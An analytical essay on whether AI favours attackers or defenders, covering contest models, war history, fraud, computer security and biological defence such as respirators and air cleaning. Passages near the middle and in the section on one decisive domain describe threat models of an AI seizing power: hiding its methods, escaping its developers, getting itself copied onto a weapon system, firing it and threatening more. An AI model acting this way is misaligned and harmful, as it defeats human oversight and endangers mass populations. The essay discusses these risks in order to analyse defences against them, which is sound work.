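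They also study opponents who meet in several contests at once. Suppose the attacker and defender in the last column of the table fight three contests, and whoever wins at least two takes the whole $100. The only fixed levels of effort that Fan and colleagues' formulas allow would give the defender a 10 percent chance of the prize, worth about $10, at a cost of about $15. The defender would rather quit, but then the attacker could cut its own effort to almost nothing and the defender would want to come back, so neither side can settle on a fixed level of effort.

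AI may also help attackers by making a defender's existing tools less effective, as when a spammer learns what a filter looks for. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) adds this effect to a Tullock contest over computer security. Suppose attackers without AI succeed half the time, and a defender's AI tools cut that to 17 percent. If AI then doubles the strength of the attacks, they succeed 29 percent of the time. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defender's tools, they succeed 40 percent of the time. A defender who has invested more gives attackers more to undermine, so defensive spending can lead attackers to spend more too, at least up to a point.

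A defender can do better by moving first. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender of an AI system who invests in finding flaws and repairing break-ins, and an attacker who sees this investment before deciding how hard to search. If the defender invests enough, the attacker in the model doesn't search at all.

The same can happen in the simple contest. Suppose the prize is $100, each unit of attack costs $2 and each unit of defense costs $1. Once the defender has visibly committed 50 units, the first unit of attack would gain the attacker no more than the $2 it costs, so the attacker stays away. The defender is left with $50, compared with about $44 if both had moved at the same time.

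Now suppose AI halves the cost of attack to $1. Deterrence would take 100 units and cost the defender the full value of what it is protecting. The defender does better by committing 25 units, but the attacker, which was previously deterred, then wins half the time. If AI had halved both sides' costs, the defender could still have deterred the attacker for $50.

### Why an even contest can be the worst

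In the table, total spending is highest when the two sides are evenly matched. The same effect helps explain why Trager, Bressler and Dafoe found that states can fare worst when offense has only a middling advantage. Their model includes a number *m* that multiplies the attacker's forces. With arms *a* for the attacker and *d* for the defender, the attacker wins with probability *ma*/(*ma* + *d*). They also assume that each military operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(*m* + 1), after which the war continues. From these assumptions one can work out how much extra arms help and how long a war lasts:

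| *m* | Attacker's chance with equal arms | With 10% more arms | Average number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (defense favored) | 9.1% | 9.9% | 11 |
| 1 (even) | 50% | 52.4% | 2 |
| 10 (offense favored) | 90.9% | 91.7% | 1.1 |

States can deter the long war in the first row cheaply. As attacking gets easier, they have to buy more arms to keep the peace, until they can't afford enough. Wars that break out when the contest is nearly even are especially costly, because a few more arms make the most difference then and both states buy a lot of them. As offense gains further, who attacks matters more than how many arms each state has, and wars end sooner.

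Napoleon's campaigns fit this pattern. He invaded Prussia in 1806 with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was much harder to attack, so in 1812 he assembled 685,000 men, and most of them died, deserted or became prisoners.

An important exception to this result is that nobody attacks, however easy attacking becomes, if even a certain victory would leave the attacker worse off. Trager and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may put many countries in this position.

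The claim that a strong offensive advantage is better than a middling one also depends on how the model adds up the two states' welfare. With a strong offensive advantage, one state eliminates the other and never needs to buy arms again. The historical example given is Japan, where siege cannons and permanent armies helped three warlords end more than a century of civil war by 1600. But the eliminated state gets nothing, and its people might not consider a quick defeat the second-best outcome.

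This benefit of strong offense doesn't extend to most other contests in which AI helps attackers. A swindler who defrauds one victim moves on to the next, and no gang will take over the whole market for fraud. A lopsided contest may still lead both sides to spend less, as in the Tullock example, but it doesn't permanently end the attacks.

### Does the balance ever change for long?

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that even huge improvements in technology have had little lasting effect on the balance. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of people who died in war each year varied widely but showed almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to air strikes. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither overrun the internet nor been eliminated. The cost of sequencing a human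 genome has fallen about a millionfold, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security. If a technology makes attack easier for everyone, each side gains as an attacker and loses as a defender, so the balance of power may hardly change.

A follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), adds that forecasts often assume attackers will improve while defenders don't adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot an American president, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any effective protection that cost less than the carriers it expected to lose. The damage predicted without adaptation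 is therefore an upper limit on the cost to the defender.

This is a good warning against extrapolating one side's progress, but the limit holds only if defenders respond. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations with outdated security, notes that any prediction that defense will gain assumes that companies will invest in it. Unlike a navy, which has a budget for new threats, a small clinic may have nobody whose job is to notice them.

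The war deaths are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the graph uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a tenfold rise look small. The death rate moves between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year. At today's population, that is about 80,000 to 8 million deaths a year, so millions of people could die in a single year without the rate leaving this range.

Death rates are also the wrong measure of the offense-defense balance. The First World War was extremely deadly partly because defense was so strong that neither side could win quickly. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is nearly certain that the four largest political groups of 100,000 years ago controlled less than 1 percent. That suggests conquest has become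 easier over the very long run, although better government and transport could explain much of the change.

O'Keefe also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. By his reading of the graph, no conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 in a year, but several have since. One reader replied that wars may simply involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's people but added little to the global total.

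Encryption has given defenders a lasting advantage in computer security. During the Second World War, governments assembled teams of mathematicians to read each other's messages, and they often succeeded. For decades, anyone has been able to download encryption software that even a major government would struggle to break directly. AI may erode some of this advantage, as the attack on the signature scheme HAWK suggests, but defenders have already had it for half a century.

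That shift is hard to see in cybercrime figures because people put more valuable things online once they could protect them. Harm can also disappear from the figures when people adjust. Suppose an online shop's profit before fraud is 5 percent of sales. If fraud rises from 1 percent of sales to 8 percent, the shop closes and its recorded fraud losses fall to zero. The figures leave out the loss of that business and of the shops that nobody opens.

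The genome evidence covers too short a period to be reassuring. Sequencing became affordable to ordinary laboratories only in the past decade or so, and reading a genome is just one of many skills needed to make a weapon. A person who wants to spread a disease may not care about defending anything afterward, in which case Tabarrok's explanation for stability doesn't apply. In 2025 the research organization RAND concluded that biology currently favors the attacker, according to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

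Most of the contests Cunningham lists have the same gap. A student who submits an AI-written essay doesn't have to check anyone else's essays, and a spammer doesn't need a spam filter. Tabarrok's explanation works best for rival states, and perhaps for bargaining, where each side tries to learn the other's limit while hiding its own.

O'Keefe's most important objection is that a temporary advantage can be decisive, which a stable average over six centuries doesn't rule out. A conquered people gains little if its conqueror later loses that advantage. He is mainly concerned with an AI system that tries to seize power from humanity. Such a system might keep its methods secret, or win before people could copy them, and it might not share the biological weaknesses it exploited.

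A temporary advantage matters less in contests that repeat, but it can still do serious harm, as Russia's jet drones did while Ukraine's defenses were catching up.

### When technology changes quickly

Cunningham suggests in one line of his draft that fast technical change favors offense, but he doesn't argue for it. A reader of Tabarrok's post offers a possible reason, which is that if defenders have a delay they can't shorten, it matters more as everything else speeds up.

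Suppose attackers invent a new method every 100 days and defenders need 20 days to counter each one. Defenders are then exposed 20 percent of the time. If AI makes both sides four times faster, a new method arrives every 25 days, defenders counter it in five, and they are still exposed 20 percent of the time. But if 15 of the original 20 days are spent on meetings and approvals that AI doesn't speed up, the response still takes more than 16 days, and defenders are exposed 65 percent of the time.

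New targets can have a similar effect. Majumdar and Chavan calculate how long defenders must test an AI system to close off every possible attack. Suppose there are 1,000 possible attacks, each round of testing has at least a 5 percent chance of finding any given one that is still open, and repairs always work and last. After 231 rounds, the defender can be 99 percent sure of having closed them all. Doubling the number of attacks adds only 14 rounds. But if the system keeps gaining features that create new attacks, some attack may be open at any given moment, even if the defender eventually closes each one.

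These arguments depend on the defender being slower, and sometimes the defender moves first. Mozilla, for example, searched Firefox for security flaws with an AI model that most attackers couldn't use. Machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders at the start of the First World War, and attackers took years to find good ways to counter them. Every major Allied offensive on the Western Front in 1915 failed. By 1918 both sides were breaking through with new infantry and artillery tactics, and the Allies also had tanks.

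Fast change therefore seems to favor whichever side can use a new tool before the other has adapted. Attackers often have this advantage because they need less permission and can tolerate more mistakes. Restricting access to the strongest AI models can give defenders the advantage instead, but only briefly. If open-weight models are four months behind and the typical organization takes 107 days to install a patch, defenders have about two weeks to find a flaw and write the patch if it is to be installed before open-weight models catch up.

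In Bono's model, both sides end up at the same levels of investment wherever they begin, though he notes that waiting still does harm along the way. This convergence requires that the attacker's AI doesn't erode defenses too steeply. Otherwise, the model can have several equilibria, and early events could determine which one the two sides reach.

Even a contest with only one equilibrium may end before the sides reach it. Trager, Bressler and Dafoe compare the German invasions of France in 1940 and the Soviet Union in 1941. France lost before its army could learn to deal with fast-moving tank divisions. The Soviet army suffered about four million casualties in six months, including three million prisoners, but it had room to retreat. By 1943 it had learned to build layered defenses, and it stopped the German attack at Kursk. Cash reserves and backups give a business time to learn, as distance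 did for the Soviet Union, because a company that can restore its files after a break-in has a chance to learn from it.

Rapid change also makes it easier to misjudge whether offense or defense has the advantage. Germany and France made this mistake in August 1914, when each attacked believing that offense had the advantage. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that such beliefs affect whether war breaks out more than the actual balance does. An army that has just acquired thousands of autonomous drones could easily make the same mistake.

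### Is there a balance at all?

The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, from the blog The Course Correct, objects to the idea of a single balance. It describes an invented country, Countryland, and its mountainous neighbor, Nationplace. Attacking Nationplace would cost Countryland three times what Nationplace would spend on defense, a ratio of 3:1. But Nationplace could attack Countryland, which is exposed, for a sixth of what Countryland would need to spend on defense, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives a "compound" balance of 1:2, which favors attack overall even though invading Nationplace would be very hard.

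Countryland then builds walls, which raise the second ratio to 1:1 and the compound balance to 3:1, so both countries now do better by defending. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of biological weapons, which it had not used for fear that the disease would spread home. The walls make that less likely, so attacking Countryland becomes more attractive. Although the walls are purely defensive and reduce the risk of war between the first two countries, they raise the risk of a much worse war with Stateground.

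The essay uses this story to criticize people who hope to make AI and biotechnology safe mainly by speeding up defensive inventions. It argues that peace depends more on alliances and other statecraft. One invented example can't establish that, and the Stateground case relies on an unusual side effect of walls. But it is common for protection of one target to endanger another. Bono argues that when attackers choose the most profitable victim, much private spending on security only sends them to someone else. Sharing information about attacks would help everyone, but each company has too little reason to pay for it.

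Combining the balances into one number doesn't solve the problem. The essay gives Countryland and Stateground a compound balance of 1:50 and Nationplace a balance of 3:1, then tries a geometric mean of the two, which is about 1:4. This gives both conflicts equal weight, although one might kill far more people. According to the essay, nobody has settled how to combine the balances.

Cunningham's claim survives most of this criticism because he makes a separate guess for each contest and asks how AI will change that contest, rather than relying on a single balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise argues that asking whether the balance now favors offense or defense is less useful than asking whether and how AI will shift it. One can answer the second question for a particular contest without comparing it to any other.

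The objection is more serious for his table, because many of its rows combine contests that could favor opposite sides. The row "Compromise a server" covers both an attack on a company that installs patches within hours and one on a factory that never installs them. A useful prediction would at least include how quickly the defender can respond.

His table gives each contest its own row, so it leaves out the effects of one contest on another. If better protection against impersonation pushed British swindlers toward investment and romance scams, the table would show a success for defenders but not how much of the fraud had just moved to those scams.

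## Why it matters that many domains shift at once

Attackers can move between domains, so the value of one defense depends on the others. Suppose a scammer can make $3,000 a month by impersonating banks, $2,800 from fake investments or $2,500 from romance scams. If banks halve the income from impersonation, the scammer switches to fake investments and loses only $200 a month. Halving the income from either of the other scams alone changes nothing, because the scammer wasn't running them. But if defenders halve the income from all three, the scammer makes $1,500 at most, so victims save $1,500 a month.

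Attackers who can choose will go where AI has helped them most, so they need an improvement in only one area. If AI doubled the takings from romance scams and left other scams unchanged, the swindler would switch to romance scams and make $5,000. Cunningham's near-even tally of guesses therefore doesn't imply that attackers and defenders would fare equally well.

Many people who misuse AI can't easily switch from one domain to another. A student who gives up on AI-written essays, for example, won't start breaking into servers. AI probably makes switching easier for criminals, since the same model can write a phishing email, a fake invoice and a computer program. But there is little direct evidence of how often they switch, and the British fraud losses that are consistent with switching have other possible explanations.

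Voice cloning can also weaken security in many places at once, because banks, password help desks and families all rely on a caller's voice to recognize people. When cloning gets good enough to fool one of them, it threatens the rest, and each has to find another way to check who is calling. The work often falls on the same people. A small hospital may have one computer specialist, who now has to install more patches, replace the help desk's voice checks and train staff to resist tailored phishing. If each job takes 15 hours a week, a specialist who works 40 hours has time for only two of them.

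Computer security affects more of the other domains than anything else on Cunningham's list. For example, an intruder who copies a company's emails learns whom the finance department pays and how the boss writes, which makes a fake invoice much harder to spot. CSET, the Georgetown center where Andrew Lohn works, points out that computer security touches nearly every part of society, and expects AI to affect it more directly than other domains because AI is itself digital.

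Failures can also spread without further action by an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital with excellent computer security may have to cancel operations if attackers shut down its suppliers.

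### Ten defenses

When each failure does limited damage, gains in some domains can make up for losses in others. Suppose ten defenses each have a 95 percent chance of holding for a year, and each failure costs $1 million. The average loss is $500,000 a year. If AI makes nine of the defenses perfect but cuts the tenth's chance of holding to 50 percent, the average loss is still $500,000.

The result is different if a single failure would be catastrophic, because then all ten defenses must hold. If each has a 95 percent chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If nine are perfect and one has a 50 percent chance, it drops to 50 percent, because the nine perfect defenses can't make up for the weak one.

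Few of Cunningham's 18 contests are catastrophic in this sense. A university survives a student who cheats, and a bank survives most frauds, so multiplying the defenders' chances of success across his whole table would not show that society is likely to collapse.

The 60 percent figure also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. That would be wrong if, for example, all ten defenders used the same AI model to spot attacks and someone found a way to fool it. The table compares independent defenses with ten that always hold or fail together:

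| | Independent | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that at least three fail | 1.2% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Society can often cope with one or two failures at a time but not with ten, so failures that share a cause can do more harm than the same number spread over many years. When an attack closes one hospital, its neighbors can take the patients, but not if the same attack has closed them too. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, though, a shared cause makes things safer, because the same number of failures falls in fewer years.

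AI can be a shared cause of failure in otherwise independent defenses. Suppose an attack must get through three independent layers of defense, each of which stops 90 percent of attempts, so that one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If AI triples the attacker's chance of getting through one layer, three attacks in 1,000 succeed. If it triples the chance at all three layers, 27 succeed. Someone who studied each layer separately would find a tripling every time and could easily miss the 27-fold increase in successful attacks.

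### One decisive domain

The Existential Risks Observatory, a group that studies threats to human survival, takes the argument further in a post on the forum LessWrong about whether AI systems that obey their owners could protect the world from one that tries to seize power. Its "single domain theorem" holds that if the attacker can win in just one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the defense fails, however strong it is elsewhere.

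The theorem is true almost by definition, because it applies only to domains where winning is enough for a takeover. The dispute is about whether any such domain exists. The group suggests that the ability to make an extremely deadly biological weapon might qualify. It also imagines an AI that escapes from its developers, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire again.

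That second plan requires success in several domains, which gives defenders several chances to stop it. If the escape, the persuasion and the use of the weapon each had an independent one-in-three chance of working, the plan would succeed one time in 27. Mass killing also wouldn't necessarily give the attacker control. An AI that caused a terrible pandemic might still depend on people to run the power stations that supply its computers. But a person or group that only wants to kill wouldn't need control.

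The group also sees defenders at a disadvantage because a defensive AI has to obey the law. A hostile AI could steal money and copy itself onto hacked computers, and the defensive AI might need permission to enter those computers and remove it. But a defender can work openly with the police, banks and internet companies, and a government can give it more legal powers. One commenter on the post thought that defenses like these could work against AI of roughly human ability, but would help only for the months or years before far more capable systems arrived. The group considers the balance uncertain.

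### Biological threats

Biology is the domain where one failure could most plausibly be catastrophic, because a disease can spread around the world from a single release. Bengio and colleagues, citing RAND's 2025 study, warn that AI may add to attackers' existing advantage there.

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes RAND's reasons for thinking that attackers have the advantage in biology. A pathogen spreads by itself, but people have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Attackers can choose from more than 1,500 known human pathogens, spend far less than it costs to protect a population, and try again if they fail. Defenders' advantages are that they have more money and better laboratories and can work in the open.

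Because of these differences, an AI tool that is equally useful to both sides may not make people safer. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange gives the example of protein-design software, which could speed up work on a vaccine and on a weapon by about the same amount, but only the weapon would then spread on its own. The two sides may also lack different things. If attackers mainly lack expertise and defenders mainly wait for trials and factories, AI that provides expertise will help attackers more.

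Nobody knows how much AI has helped would-be attackers so far. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures, but an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues describe mixed results from studies that compared people using AI with people using only the internet. Early studies found little or no benefit, while a later one found substantial help with tasks that stood in for the real ones. RAND has published a plan for preventing AI-enabled attacks, and its lead author said in August 2026 that AI hadn't yet crossed "most dangerous thresholds", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

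### Surviving until there is a vaccine

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna had a vaccine design within days. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine in December. Trials took much of the time in between, because researchers had to vaccinate tens of thousands of people and wait to see who got sick. Factories then had to make billions of doses, and many people in poor countries waited another year or more.

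AI can speed up vaccine design, which was already the fastest step. If design takes five days and the other steps take 325, instant design would save less than 2 percent of the total time. AI could save more by choosing candidates that are less likely to fail or by improving factories, but people's bodies would still take weeks to respond to a vaccine. Meanwhile, if infections double every three days unchecked, 1,000 infections become about a million in a month and a billion in two.

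The US government has prepared for outbreaks mostly by funding drugs and vaccines against particular diseases. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* notes that developing each one often takes years and costs billions of dollars. In Cunningham's terms, the defender is plugging holes one at a time when there are far too many to plug.

*The four pillars*, a proposal for biological defense, starts from the fact that a pathogen has to get into the body before it can do harm. There are only a few ways in, and the lungs are the hardest to protect because people can't stop breathing for long. A physical barrier such as a mask or an air filter doesn't have to match a particular disease, so defenders can prepare without guessing which one an attacker will choose.

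People also have to know they need protection. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research center, says public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. A disease that spread for weeks before causing symptoms could infect much of the population before doctors noticed. Laboratories can detect such a disease without knowing in advance what to look for, by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing this every day with wastewater from ten major international airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers.

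If infections double every three days, a disease detected when it has infected 0.1 percent of the population could reach nearly everyone in about a month. Making detection ten times more sensitive adds only ten days. Early detection therefore gives weeks of warning, but a vaccine takes months, and people have to avoid infection in the meantime.

*The four pillars* recommends elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. They typically keep out at least 99 percent of particles, cost less than $50 and last more than ten years in storage. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks that filter air in both directions, about one particle in 10,000 reaches the healthy person.

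Estimates of how many Americans would have to keep working outside their homes to maintain power, water and other essentials range from 12 million to 45 million. Respirators for 40 million people at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The proposal also suggests that 30 million respirators could cost less than $500 million, which would require a price below about $17 each.

Respirators work only if they fit and people keep them on. Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiling them and assume that the government will act quickly and most people will comply. Neither is certain, though people would probably be more careful with a disease that killed most of those it infected. A pathogen that persisted in soil or dust would be harder to handle, because masks on infected people can't filter what comes from the ground. For that case, Patel and colleagues examine sealed suits and shelters with filtered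 air.

Air cleaning takes less effort from people, since filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps protect everyone in a room automatically. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that widespread ventilation, filters and lamps would cut the transmission of a disease like measles by 68 percent. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, that leaves about five, so the outbreak would still grow. If each would otherwise infect 2.5, the same percentage cut would leave 0.8, and the outbreak would shrink. Air cleaning would also reduce ordinary respiratory infections, so it would be useful even without an attack.

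### Building defenses first

Air cleaning is a good example of what Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls "differential defensive acceleration". Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that do more for defense than for attack, without putting a small elite in control. The idea applies to many domains, and much of the work doesn't need an international agreement. If stronger measures became necessary, Buterin would also favor a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

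The policy is harder to apply to tools that can serve either side, such as software that searches for flaws. Bengio and colleagues also describe a program for making molecules less toxic that researchers easily altered to make them more toxic. Moulange points to a clearer case: technology for detecting whether a pathogen was engineered and tracing it to a laboratory. This technology barely helps attackers, and the fear of getting caught may deter some attacks.

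Even equipment that can only defend may make its owner more willing to attack. The Course Correct cites missile defense as a defensive technology that can be destabilizing. A country that expects to shoot down any retaliation has less reason to hold back from striking first.

Moulange supports defensive acceleration but complains that developers often release a tool and assume that defenders will use it. Software meant to speed up vaccine development won't help if vaccine developers don't need it or can't get it to run. Moulange would ask them whether they need it before building it, let them try early versions, and run randomized trials to measure how much it helps.

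### Giving defenders a head start

Moulange also wants defenders to get the strongest AI models before anyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did this for software. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces a similar program in biology. The program gives vetted developers access to GPT-Rosalind, a restricted life sciences model, to build tools for detecting and responding to outbreaks.

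A head start of a few months is long enough to patch a browser but usually too short to test and produce a new vaccine. People defending against biological attacks may do better to use the time to work on detection systems and better masks and air filters.

Early access also gives AI companies and their chosen partners a lot of power. R&D World reports that OpenAI is opening GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners. A health ministry outside that group may face the same outbreak without it. In computer security, a government with early access could keep the flaws it finds secret and use them against other countries or its own citizens. Access alone isn't enough for everyone. Corsi and colleagues warn that people with poor internet connections or little technical knowledge may be unable to use AI to defend themselves.

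### Adapting to AI that everyone has

Restricting access to an AI capability gets harder as more developers learn to build equally capable models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend also reducing the harm a capability does once it is widely available. They distinguish between avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. In the case of scam calls that use cloned voices, prosecuting scammers could deter some calls, hanging up and calling the real person could stop others from succeeding, and bank refunds could help people who were still fooled.

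Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely even more on this kind of resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, leaving time to adapt. They oppose confining powerful models to a few companies, partly because a society that depends on such a restriction is vulnerable when the restriction fails. They would rather strengthen many overlapping protections, including existing ones such as email filters that catch phishing whether a person or an AI wrote it.

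Their approach suits most of the contests in Cunningham's table, because schools, banks and employers can learn from early failures. It is less suited to a pandemic that could kill millions of people before anyone learned from it. But monitoring sewage and stockpiling masks are ordinary public health measures, so people who disagree about AI can agree on much of the defense against biological attacks.

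They disagree more about restricting access to AI models and biological data. According to Axios, RAND's plan recommends protecting some of the biological tools and datasets that are contributing to medical advances. The restrictions would slow some legitimate research and would have to cover a field that is now mostly open. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools, which found that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

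The people who pay for resilience get only a small part of the benefit. A company that funded disease monitoring at airports would also protect its competitors. Bengio and colleagues report that there is little evidence of how well most resilience measures would work, and that spending on resilience to AI is still small compared with spending on AI itself. A UK AI Security Institute program to protect societal systems, for example, awarded grants totaling up to £4 million.

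Checking people's identities instead of judging their voices, faces or writing could help in many domains. Reliable checks would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts, apply for a job under a false name or return to a bug bounty program after a ban. But if people had to use the same identity everywhere, anyone with access to the records could connect a worker's anonymous complaint to their job application. Cryptography can let people prove that they are real and have only one account without revealing their names. Whoever issues the credentials could still refuse them to a dissident or an immigrant without papers, though. And if many organizations relied on the same identity system, a thief who could forge its credentials might get past all of them.
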